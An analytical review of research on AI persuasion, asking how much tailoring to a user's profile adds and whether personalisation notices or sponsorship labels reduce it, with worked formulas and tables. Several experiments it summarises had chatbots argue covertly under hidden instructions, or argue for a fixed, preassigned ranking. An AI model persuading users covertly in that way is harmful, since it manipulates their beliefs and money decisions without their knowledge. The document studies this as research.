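# Do Disclosures of Personalization Protect Users from Tailored AI Persuasion?

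## What counts as tailoring, disclosure and protection?

Personalized persuasion means tailoring an attempt to influence someone to what the sender knows about them. Marketers divided audiences into segments long before social media, political campaigns took up the practice, and AI assistants can now tailor messages during a conversation. A common safeguard is disclosure, a label or notice that gives the reader some fact about the message, such as who paid for it. Psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have run many experiments on such notices, but very few of them have involved a notice that an AI assistant tailored its answer to the user.

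OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that subscribers in the United States could connect their bank and card accounts. It includes two answers to the same request for help with saving money. The first is generic and suggests ordering takeout twice a week instead of five times and automatically moving $75 a week into savings. The second is tailored to the user. It opens its advice with "At a $110K salary", cites about $1,620 of spending on restaurants and drinks since February, and proposes a cap of $450 a month. ChatGPT can also store goals and debts that the user mentions as "financial memories". OpenAI wants users to be able to go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving the chat.

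The second answer is probably better. But suppose the assistant is recommending a card and has information that this user values security. It could use that information to find a card that suits her, or it could recommend the same card it would recommend to anyone, describing it to her as the safe choice and to her neighbour as the adventurous one. The two would look much the same to her.

### Targeting, and two sources of tailoring

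Targeting is choosing who receives a message, as when a bank shows an advertisement only to people who earn more than $100,000. Tailoring is changing the content or framing to fit the recipient, as when the bank writes one version for savers and another for travellers. Campaigns often do both at once. Tailoring is what matters in a chat, because the user is already there.

*Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2008) defines tailoring as creating communications "individualized for their receivers" in the expectation of a larger effect. Tailoring a message is separate from telling receivers that it is tailored, and a sender can do either without the other. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* contrasts the announcement, "This information is especially designed for you", with the practice of giving arguments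 for eating fruit only to people who say they eat none.

An assistant can tailor its replies to a profile, meaning connected accounts, saved instructions and memory, or to the views a user states in the chat. Researchers call it sycophancy when a system agrees with stated views regardless of their merit. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed the ranking with an AI that argued for an order assigned by the researchers, and then ranked the stocks again. The AI always had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it. In half of the conversations, it also had the participant's income, occupation, household and values, with instructions to tie every reply to a fact about the participant's life. Comparing the two halves therefore isolates the effect of tailoring to the profile.

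Memory blurs the line between conversation and profile, because an opinion that a user voices in one chat can later become a profile entry. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. It detected an explicit request to remember something behind only 4% of them, and ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked. Of all the memories, 52% held psychological information, such as a user's beliefs, desires or feelings, including a fear of failure over major career decisions. A "based on your profile" notice therefore refers to a profile that many users did not knowingly write.

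### What a notice can reveal

Five different facts can go into a notice, and any of them might accompany the credit card recommendation.

| Fact revealed | Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Sponsorship label | "The card issuer paid for this placement." |
| That an AI system is speaking | AI label | "You are chatting with an AI system." |
| That the sender fitted the content to this reader | Tailoring notice | "We adapted this answer to you." |
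| Which data the sender used | Tailoring notice with data | "We used your salary and your restaurant spending." |
| What the sender wants | Intent disclosure | "This assistant is trying to get you to apply." |

A user learns nothing about her salary data from the AI label, and she doesn't learn from the sponsorship label that somebody else would have seen different wording. Results for one kind of notice apply to another only if there is reason to think both work the same way. Researchers act as if the differences matter. Rahman and colleagues, for example, held back what the table calls an intent disclosure. They waited until the end of the experiment to tell participants that the AI's ranking had been fixed in advance, because knowing this might have changed how people took the recommendation.

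### How a notice should work

Most experiments on disclosure rely on one theory from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. They called this persuasion knowledge. People use it to judge both a product and its seller.

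Under this theory, a disclosure works in steps. The reader notices the label, understands it, recognizes an attempt to persuade, discounts the message, and decides differently. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, tested several of these steps with Facebook posts. They distinguished conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is recognizing that a post is advertising, from attitudinal persuasion knowledge, which is the distrust that may follow. The last step in their study was a lower intention to like, share or comment on the post, which is a smaller decision than whether to buy something.

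A disclosure can fail at any step in the chain, including the first. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies of sponsored content. In the studies of television programs and films, the share of viewers who remembered seeing the disclosure ranged from 16% to 76%.

Next, the reader may misunderstand the disclosure. "Personalized" might mean that the assistant used her name, left out irrelevant material, or picked the argument most likely to persuade her, and only the last calls for much caution. A label also adds little to recognition if the reader already knows she is looking at an advertisement, which is how Boerman and colleagues explain why the word "Sponsored" made a difference on a celebrity's post but not on a brand's. An assistant may pose the opposite problem, because a user who thinks of it as a helper can read a tailoring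 notice as a description of good service.

Discounting a tailored answer is difficult. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports experiments on people's motives and their wariness of advertising. When signs of manipulation were present but not glaring, people focused on gains judged brands differently from people focused on avoiding losses, and prompting suspicion brought the first group's judgments into line with the second's. So the same cue puts some readers on guard but not others. Even a wary reader doesn't see the untailored answer, so she has to guess how far the tailoring moved her before she can correct for it. That correction changes her decision only if it is large enough to change which option she prefers.

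Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of users notice a label, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those recognize persuasion, half of those discount the message, and half of those choose differently as a result. The label would then change the choices of only about 8% of users, even though at least half of the remaining users get through each step.

The chain also assumes that recognition leads to distrust, but a reader who recognizes a tactic and thinks it fair may trust the sender more. Hawkins and colleagues list overt claims that a message is customized among the techniques for making health messages work better, which means that health communicators have used something very like a tailoring notice to persuade.

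### How much protection?

In this report, a notice protects people if it brings their beliefs or choices closer to what they would have been after an untailored version of the same case. Making people feel informed does not count as protection, nor does making them think less of the assistant if they still follow its advice.

Three quantities are enough for a first measure. Let T be the effect of the tailored message, D the effect of the same message with a notice, and U the effect of the untailored message. T − U is then the tailoring advantage, whose size varies a good deal between studies, and the share of it that the notice removes is

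(T − D) / (T − U).

Suppose an untailored recommendation moves people 10 points toward a product, a tailored one moves them 13, and a tailored one with a notice moves them 12. The notice has removed (13 − 12) / (13 − 10), or one third, of the tailoring advantage. If the recommendation with the notice moved people 10 points, the notice would have removed all of the advantage. If it moved them 9, the share removed would be 133%, which means that people gave the message less weight than they would have given the untailored version. If it moved them 14, the share would be −33%, which means that the notice made the message more persuasive.

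U has to come from a plain version of the same case, because a message that fits the reader badly would make tailoring look more powerful than it is. When T and U are close together, the fraction's denominator is tiny and the result is unstable. When tailoring gives no advantage, there is nothing to remove. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found such a case when it compared four versions of an AI assistant. The most persuasive was the neutral version, which did not tailor its explanations.

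We also need a fourth measurement, V, which is the effect of the untailored message with the same notice attached. With the other numbers unchanged, if V is 9, the notice took one point off both messages. Readers have become more distrustful in general, and tailoring still adds three points (12 − 9). If V is 10, the notice weakened only the tailored message. Readers have learned to correct for tailoring, which now adds two points (12 − 10). The formula gives one third in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

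Experimenters often leave out this fourth condition. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people political advertisements that matched their personality, with and without a warning popup, and advertisements that did not match, always without the popup. Adding a warning to an unmatched advertisement is awkward because "we tailored this to you" would be false. Researchers can explain the deception afterwards, which a company cannot do. A more general disclosure, such as "This assistant may tailor its answers", would avoid the problem because it would be true of both tailored and untailored messages.

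Removing more of the advantage is not always better. If a notice leads the user to discount the second savings plan, she gives less weight to advice based on what she actually spends. Carrella and colleagues faced the same problem. The advertisements in their first study included government recommendations, such as COVID-19 measures, but they dropped these from the next study because the popup could have flagged valid scientific advice as microtargeting. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was good. An experiment can detect this drawback only if some of the tailored messages are right and others are wrong. The stock-ranking task could not detect it because the task was designed to have no correct answer.

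### Effect on what?

T, D and U need a scale, and researchers use at least four. They ask people to rate the source's trustworthiness or likeability, ask how persuasive a message seems (perceived persuasiveness), measure attitudes before and after the message, or record what people choose.

These measures can give different results even within a single experiment. Rahman and colleagues gave an AI the profiles of some participants, and 59.2% of those participants changed their stock ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Yet the two groups did not detectably differ in how correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable they found the AI, or in how their stated likelihood of investing changed. The gap in that likelihood between the AI's top and bottom stocks shifted in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with the profile and 27.4 without it. Measuring only trust, or only investment likelihood,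 would have suggested that the tailoring had no effect. Participants who got the tailored arguments did recognize them as tailored, and they reported more influence on their decision than the others did.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 407 participants read expert advice to approve a risk budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Explaining the arguments in terms of a participant's job or hobbies changed how much confidence in the experts fell, but did not detectably change how many people reversed their decision.

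Perceived persuasiveness is the most disputed of the four. Carrella and colleagues measured it with items such as "Overall, I like this ad". Critics object that the messages a group rates as persuasive may not be the ones that persuade. Carrella and colleagues point to research on vaping prevention, where advertisements rated higher at the outset led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. That research is reasonable support for using ratings of ordinary messages. Notices raise a further problem, because a reader who has just seen a warning may be reluctant to admit that an advertisement works on her, whether or not it does. Choices deserve the most weight, and choices involving real money deserve more than rankings of anonymous companies.

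### When is an effect too small to matter?

These figures are all estimates from samples. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. An interval that includes zero may also include large effects, so it does not show that a notice has no effect. To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose a margin below which an effect would not matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval (by convention the 90% one) lies within that margin.

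The result of an equivalence test depends on its margin. In the last of the three main studies by Carrella and colleagues, the popup lowered persuasiveness ratings by 0.063 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.126. This effect was just distinguishable from zero, but it also passed the equivalence test, so the researchers treated it as practically zero. The test's margin was 0.126, a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread). But the advantage of the matched advertisements in that study was only 0.171. By the formula, the popup removed about 37% of that advantage, and the effect of a popup that removed 70% would still have been smaller than the margin. The 37% is very uncertain, because the interval for the advantage ran from 0.014 to 0.328. A margin set as a fraction of the tailoring advantage would have made a better test of protection,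 though passing it would have required a much larger sample.

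## How much does tailoring add to a message's influence?

Psychologists tested tailored messages long before chatbots could write them. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of motivational matching, in which a message appeals to something that already motivates its audience, such as a value they hold. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was about 0.2. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which means the average reader of a matched message would be more persuaded than about two thirds of the people in the other group.

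The measured effect of tailoring depends on what the comparison group read. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) point out that studies commonly fail to separate the benefit of a message that fits from the harm of one that clashes. Let M be the effect of a mismatched message. Comparing matched with mismatched readers gives T − M, which equals (T − U) + (U − M). The first term is the tailoring advantage, and the second is the harm of the mismatch. In the paper's two experiments with American adults, the harm of a political mismatch, such as giving liberals an appeal to conservative values, was greater than the benefit of a match. Where that holds, the tailoring advantage accounts for less than half of the gap between matched and mismatched messages. A sender who knows nothing about the reader would normally send a generic message, so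 a correlation of 0.2 probably overstates what tailoring adds.

A tougher comparison comes from 2022 experiments on political advertising, which MIT News described in *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023). Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues showed more than 23,000 people video ads about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. They used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on whom. They then gave each of more than 5,000 new participants a random ad, the single best ad for the whole population, the ad the model picked for them, or only basic information about the policy. The researchers called using the model's picks targeting, but choosing a message to suit someone who will see one anyway is a simple form of tailoring.

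Ads matched to people's traits were up to 70% more effective than the single best ad. Matching on as many as four traits worked no better than matching on one, such as party affiliation. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. A 70% gain can be small in absolute terms. If the single best ad raised support by 2 points, an ad that was 70% more effective would raise it by 3.4.

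### Total influence and the part due to tailoring

Headlines about AI persuasion usually concern the whole effect of a conversation. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaded people more than elite debaters did, a group that included four world champions. This is good evidence that the whole effect is large, but on its own it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from knowing the listener.

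*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much AI models persuade people and how much personalization adds. The study had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and recorded their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The newest models dated from early 2025. The most persuasive of the leading models, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.76 points further than a control group. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64.

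The researchers tried three ways of personalizing messages. They put the participant's initial attitude, and the participant's written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations together with those attitudes and nine demographic and political facts about each person. They also trained a second model to choose, from several candidate replies, the one most likely to persuade that person. None of these methods added more than 1 point in any of the studies. By comparison, telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

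Tailoring's 0.43-point advantage is about 4% of GPT-4o's 11.76-point effect. This share is rough because 0.43 is an average over many models. In conversations like these, a notice that removed the entire tailoring advantage and nothing else would leave about 96% of the assistant's influence in place.

However, even the models without personal data could respond to whatever participants said in the chat. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the effect of having personal data in advance, not the effect of tailoring during the conversation, which may be larger. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 2.94 and 3.60 points further than a static 200-word message by the same model, and some of that difference could come from answering each person's own objections. This experiment can't show how much, because a conversation also gives the model room for more arguments.

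### Experiments that found an advantage

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, matched ads to openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty and self-examination. They ran four studies in the UK, one with 440 participants and three with about 800 each. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads, and the researchers scored both participants and ads for openness. With real Facebook ads, each standard deviation of distance between a participant's openness score and the ad's lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale.

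The team then asked two AI models to rewrite the ads for people high or low in openness. Each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader lowered ratings by 0.03 with the February 2023 version of ChatGPT and by 0.01 with the older GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up across an electorate. In their simulation, removing the typical mismatch lifted 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 above the midpoint of the rating scale, and they count these people as persuaded. But crossing the midpoint is weak evidence of persuasion, because someone whose rating of an ad rises from 2.9 to 3.1 may not have changed her mind about the policy, let alone her vote.

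*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion among 900 people who took part in short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates with a human opponent who did not have it (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

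The 81.2% combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% above the same human baseline. The data therefore multiplied the odds by 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49, a tailoring advantage of about 49%. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the evidence for the 81.2%. Its P value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if tailoring did nothing, was 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

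It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi and colleagues compared features such as analytical language, emotional tone and readability, and GPT-4's arguments looked much the same with or without the data. Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who did not. Still, the study measured changes in opinion after a real exchange of arguments, which is stronger evidence than ratings of an ad.

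### Experiments that found little or none

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 in July 2023 to write 200-word messages on four political issues. Some of their 8,587 American participants read messages that GPT-4 had tailored using one to nine facts about them, such as age, occupation and party. Others read a generic message, a message tailored to the wrong facts, or nothing. On average across the issues, the tailored messages moved support by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated gain of 0.13 points for each additional fact was not significant either.

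*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments, run in May 2024 and also using GPT-4. The model argued against participants' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on politics in the classroom (1,819). The messages and chats shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and a single message written for the participant did roughly as well as a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of more than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they rule out a large tailoring advantage. They could easily have missed one of 0.43 points, so their result does not conflict with the estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues.

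In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, tailoring made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral. Explaining the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies reduced its effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. When the tone was warm, with praise and emojis, the same statistical model implies that tailoring added about 4 points. The warm, tailored version did no better than the neutral, untailored one. The assistant ran on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than the others. In every version, including those without tailoring, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

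The experiment's design may explain some of the backfire. The tailored answers began with "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the participant's field or hobby, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, had instructed GPT-4 to conceal its use of personal facts. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment therefore received something close to a tailoring notice, so the comparison is nearer to D − U than to T − U. The analogies also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the loss from tailoring was no longer significant, but tailoring had itself changed both, so the adjusted result is inconclusive.

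### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Model | Fitted to | Compared with | Outcome | Advantage of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | GPT-3; ChatGPT (February 2023) | Personality | Ads that fit less well | Rated persuasiveness | Very small |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Demographics and party | GPT-4 without the data | Opinion | About 49% in odds |
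| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 (July 2023) | Demographics and politics | Generic and wrongly fitted messages | Opinion | None detected over generic |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 (May 2024) | Demographics and views | Generic message | Opinion | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 19 models, up to early 2025 | Views, demographics and politics | Same methods without the data | Opinion | 0.43 points |
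| Yazan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (2026) | Work, studies or hobbies | Same arguments, plainly explained | Confidence; decision | Negative in a neutral tone; none detected on decisions |

One popular explanation is that demographics are the wrong thing to match. According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait should not help if the trait isn't psychologically important to the person, and that personality or moral values would work better. Matz and colleagues (2024) matched messages to psychological profiles and did find an advantage. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their own result does not show that AI personalization is ineffective in general. They had also suggested that GPT-4 might represent the beliefs of particular groups poorly, and so write to a stereotype.

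But this explanation accounts for little of the rest of the table. Salvi and colleagues used plain demographics and found one of the clearer advantages, while Simchon and colleagues matched on personality and found a tiny one. Whether the personal fact is relevant to the decision may matter more. A hobby has no bearing on the right budget for a flood barrier, but a salary affects how much someone can save, so an assistant that knows it can offer a reason that a generic message could not contain. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where the AI had relevant facts, tailoring had a much larger effect on choices than it had on opinions in most of the political studies. This is a conjecture, as no experiment here compared relevant with irrelevant facts while holding everything else constant.

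The choice of comparison has clearer effects, as Hackenburg and Margetts's results on NATO show. Messages fitted to the reader raised support by 5.62 points, wrongly fitted messages by 0.96 and generic messages by 8.37. Tailoring therefore did 4.66 points better than wrongly fitted messages but 2.75 points worse than generic ones, and both differences were statistically significant. If the study had left out the generic messages, its results would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring.

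Yazan and colleagues describe another case, in which Lin and colleagues gave everyone in three political persuasion experiments a chatbot that personalized its answers. An analysis after the fact identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group whose chatbot did not personalize and found no significant difference. The ad ratings that Simchon and colleagues collected also lack a neutral ad for comparison, so they can't show whether a close match helped or a poor match hurt.

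The effect of tailoring also depends on the topic. Generic messages were more persuasive than tailored ones on sanctions against China (11.94 points versus 7.29), while tailored messages did better on digital privacy, though that difference could be due to chance. Neither kind had much effect on renewable energy, which most participants already supported. In the experiments by Tappin and colleagues, even randomly chosen ads moved opinion on universal basic income, but only the deliberately chosen ads clearly moved it on immigration. Perhaps tailoring adds more where a generic argument fails.

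Salvi and colleagues found that the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over human debaters was not significant on topics where people hold strong opinions. This does not show that strong opinions protect people from tailoring. The estimated advantage on those topics was still 64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%, and it again combined the effect of the data with the effect of using AI.

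The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. Tailoring can change one measure without detectably changing another, as in the flood-barrier and stock-ranking experiments. A small change in confidence may not alter a yes-or-no decision, and a rating can miss a change that shows up when people have to choose.

The smaller the tailoring advantage, the more people an experiment needs to test whether a notice reduces it. Suppose a notice halves the advantage, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the advantage is 0.43 points, and opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's starting views, the experiment needs about 76,000 people in each group. If the advantage is the 24 percentage points that profile data added to the share of people who changed their stock ranking, it needs about 260 in each group. Many political experiments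 are therefore poorly suited to detecting a protective effect, because the tailoring advantage in them is so small.

### Over days and weeks

People use the same assistant for months, so an advantage from tailoring could build up slowly as the assistant learns about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a long survey, and a third had no personal information.

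Over the days of use, participants in all three groups came to find the chatbot more competent and useful and felt closer to it, at about the same rate. Repeated use affected these ratings much more than personalization did. After the first session, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people with the plain one, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Personal data cannot be the whole reason, because on the first day the memory version had instructions to personalize but no stored memories to use. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey profile.

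The chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone of a position, so these figures describe openness to advice, not the tailoring advantage defined earlier. The number of personal details participants shared grew faster with the memory version than with the plain one, although they did not report confiding more. An assistant that remembers may therefore collect more material for tailoring later persuasion without its users noticing that they are supplying it.

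The longest experiment did not test tailoring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. These instructions differed only in which side the chatbot took, which depended on the person's earlier opinion. Users in every group could upload their preferences from another AI service, so the experiment had no untailored condition to compare with a tailored one.

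The study gives evidence about total influence in ordinary use. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation with a separate group at the end moved them by 0.36. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate for people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. The passages that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

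Experiments that pay people to sit through a political argument overstate how much an assistant could influence people by slipping politics into everyday chats. The same caveat applies to any advantage these experiments measure from tailoring, but it applies less to shopping or personal finance. Someone who asks an assistant which credit card to get has raised the subject herself, wants a full answer, and may have connected her bank account for the assistant to draw on.

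## Do people notice sponsorship labels, and what changes when they do?

Researchers have studied sponsorship labels more than any other kind of notice. These labels don't disclose tailoring, but a tailoring notice in a chat would face some of the same obstacles. Like a sponsorship label, it would be a few words beside something the user wants to read, so the user might not see it.

### How many people see a label

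In the studies that Boerman and van Reijmersdal reviewed, recall of labels varied a lot even within one medium. In two studies of video news releases (promotional clips that companies supply free to news stations), 47% of viewers recalled the label in one and 19% in the other. In print, 29% of people who read a labeled advertorial (an advertisement laid out like a magazine article) recalled the label.

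People can see a label and then forget it, so recall may understate how many noticed it. One of the reviewed experiments instead used an eye tracker while participants watched a police series, and counted a label as seen if a viewer's gaze rested on it for at least 80 milliseconds. Only 8% of viewers looked at a "PP" logo, short for product placement, while 88% looked at the sentence "This program contains product placement" and 94% looked at the logo and sentence together. In another study, only 21% of participants knew what the logo meant.

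A label's position also affects whether readers notice it. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two experiments on native advertising, which is paid articles that look like a website's own stories. More readers recognized the article as advertising when the label was in the middle or at the bottom, and when it used the word "advertising" or "sponsored". According to the marketing news site Netimperative, eye tracking showed that 40% of readers saw a label at the top of the page, 60% saw one at the bottom, and 90% saw one in an outlined box in the middle of the story. Readers were also seven times more likely to identify the article as paid content when the label read "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it read "brand voice" or "presented by".

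Sponsorship labels usually go at the top of the page, but that position did worst, probably because readers go straight to the story and skip what's above it. If so, a notice inside an assistant's answer should do better than a banner above the chat, and much better than a notice in a settings menu.

Many readers who see a label still don't realize that they are reading an advertisement. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which people noticed the word "sponsored" but did not understand that somebody had paid for the content. Amazeen and Wojdynski ran an experiment with a representative sample of 800 US residents. Amazeen wrote for Truth in Advertising that fewer than 10% of them recognized a labeled article on a news website as commercial.

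Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe a study of a lifestyle program in which the label affected viewers' use of persuasion knowledge only if they recalled seeing it. This doesn't prove that labels work once people notice them, because viewers weren't randomly assigned to remember the label. Those who remembered it were probably more attentive, or more suspicious of television to begin with, and might have spotted the advertising anyway. Experiments that vary how visible the label is give better evidence. In the police series experiment, the logo and sentence together drew the most attention and produced the most recognition of advertising and the most negative attitudes toward the brand.

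### The average effect of a label

The most complete summary is *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which combines 61 papers covering 57 separate data sets, 473 estimated effects and 278,791 respondents. Every study compared people who saw a label with people who did not, so the meta-analysis excludes the experiments by Wojdynski and Evans, which compared labels with one another.

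The results are correlations between the presence of a label and people's responses. As with motivational matching, the table converts these into standard deviations. The last column gives the share of people shown a label who score above the median for people not shown one, assuming responses follow a bell curve.

| Response | Correlation with label | Change in standard deviations | Share above the mark, with label |
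|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | +0.53 | 70% |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | +0.53 | 70% |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | 0.110 | +0.22 | 59% |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | −0.27 | 40% |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 | 41% |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 | 48% |

Sponsorship labels are reasonably good at informing people, but their effect on opinions of the brand is less than half as large. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a label would lower a brand's average from 5.0 to about 4.7. That drop might matter to a brand manager, but few shoppers would switch brands because of it.

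The estimate for intentions is even smaller, about a fifth of the estimate for brand attitude. It is based on 19 data sets and is the closest the meta-analysis comes to measuring what people would do. Eisend and colleagues did not run an equivalence test on it, so labels may still change intentions a little. But anyone who treats better recognition as evidence of protection has to explain why intentions change so little.

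Sponsorship labels may affect readers in two opposing ways. *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* reports an experiment in which 133 people read a blog post about bicycle lights, with or without the line "this post is sponsored by AXA", a brand of lights. Readers who recognized the post as advertising because of the label became more critical of it, which was associated with a lower opinion of the brand and less intention to buy. However, the label also made the post seem more open about its purpose, which was associated with less criticism and more intention to buy. If both effects occur, an average close to zero could hide negative effects on some readers and positive effects on others. The experimenters randomized only the label, not readers' reactions to it, so these two explanations are less certain than the overall comparison.

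The estimates for every response in the table also varied more between studies than chance alone would produce, and those for recognition varied enormously.

### Knowing that it is an ad, and knowing what it is for

Eisend and colleagues also fitted a path model, a set of equations that estimates how much of an effect runs through each of several intermediate steps. They separated recognizing content as advertising from understanding that its purpose is to persuade, and found that the two had different effects.

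Recognition mainly improved memory. Its total effect on brand recall was 0.363, meaning that each standard deviation increase in recognition went with a 0.363 standard deviation increase in recall. On the same scale, its total effect on brand attitude was −0.023, which was indistinguishable from zero. Understanding persuasive intent mainly worsened brand attitude, with a total effect of −0.326, and had no detectable effect on recall.

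A label raised understanding by 0.182 directly. It also raised recognition by 0.255, and recognition raised understanding by 0.294, which adds about 0.075 for a total of 0.257. The effect of understanding on brand attitude was −0.326, so each standard deviation of labeling lowered brand attitude by about 0.08 standard deviations through understanding (0.257 × −0.326). Better memory of the brand offset a little of this loss, because people tended to like brands they remembered. The indirect effects totaled −0.077, with a 95% interval from −0.117 to −0.038.

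The label makes the brand easier to remember but slightly less liked, which is a mixed result for advertisers. It also suggests that a notice saying "this is an ad" achieves little unless readers go on to think about what the ad is meant to do.

The model is weaker evidence than the averages. Only the label was randomized, and the links between later steps rest on correlations, some from as few as three estimates. A person who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a sales motive. If so, part of the link between understanding and attitude comes from attitude affecting understanding. The model's almost perfect fit to the data adds little support, since it uses 19 paths to reproduce 21 correlations.

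### Wording and timing

Explicit wording helps people recognize advertising and understand its intent. Labels that contained the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.418 with recognition, compared with 0.204 for other labels. Labels that mentioned persuasive intent had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding that intent, compared with 0.203 for labels that didn't. Only six estimates came from labels that mentioned intent. Those labels also had a larger negative effect on brand attitude (−0.171 compared with −0.094), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

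An experiment in Boerman and van Reijmersdal's review gives a reason for caution about strong wording. Viewers watched a television program in which Oprah Winfrey endorsed a product. Some read that the information came from Samsung, while others read that Samsung was trying to influence them and that the program was therefore one-sided. Neither notice changed attitudes or belief in the product claims overall. The blunter notice reduced belief in the claims among viewers who found Winfrey less credible, but not among those who found her highly credible. Users who trust their AI assistant are in the same position as the viewers who found Winfrey highly credible.

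The evidence on timing is contradictory. In the meta-analysis, labels that appeared after the content had a correlation of −0.348 with brand attitude, compared with −0.048 for other labels. The gap was even wider for credibility. Yet in one experiment in the earlier review, labels shown before or during a program made attitudes less favorable, while labels shown afterward had no effect.

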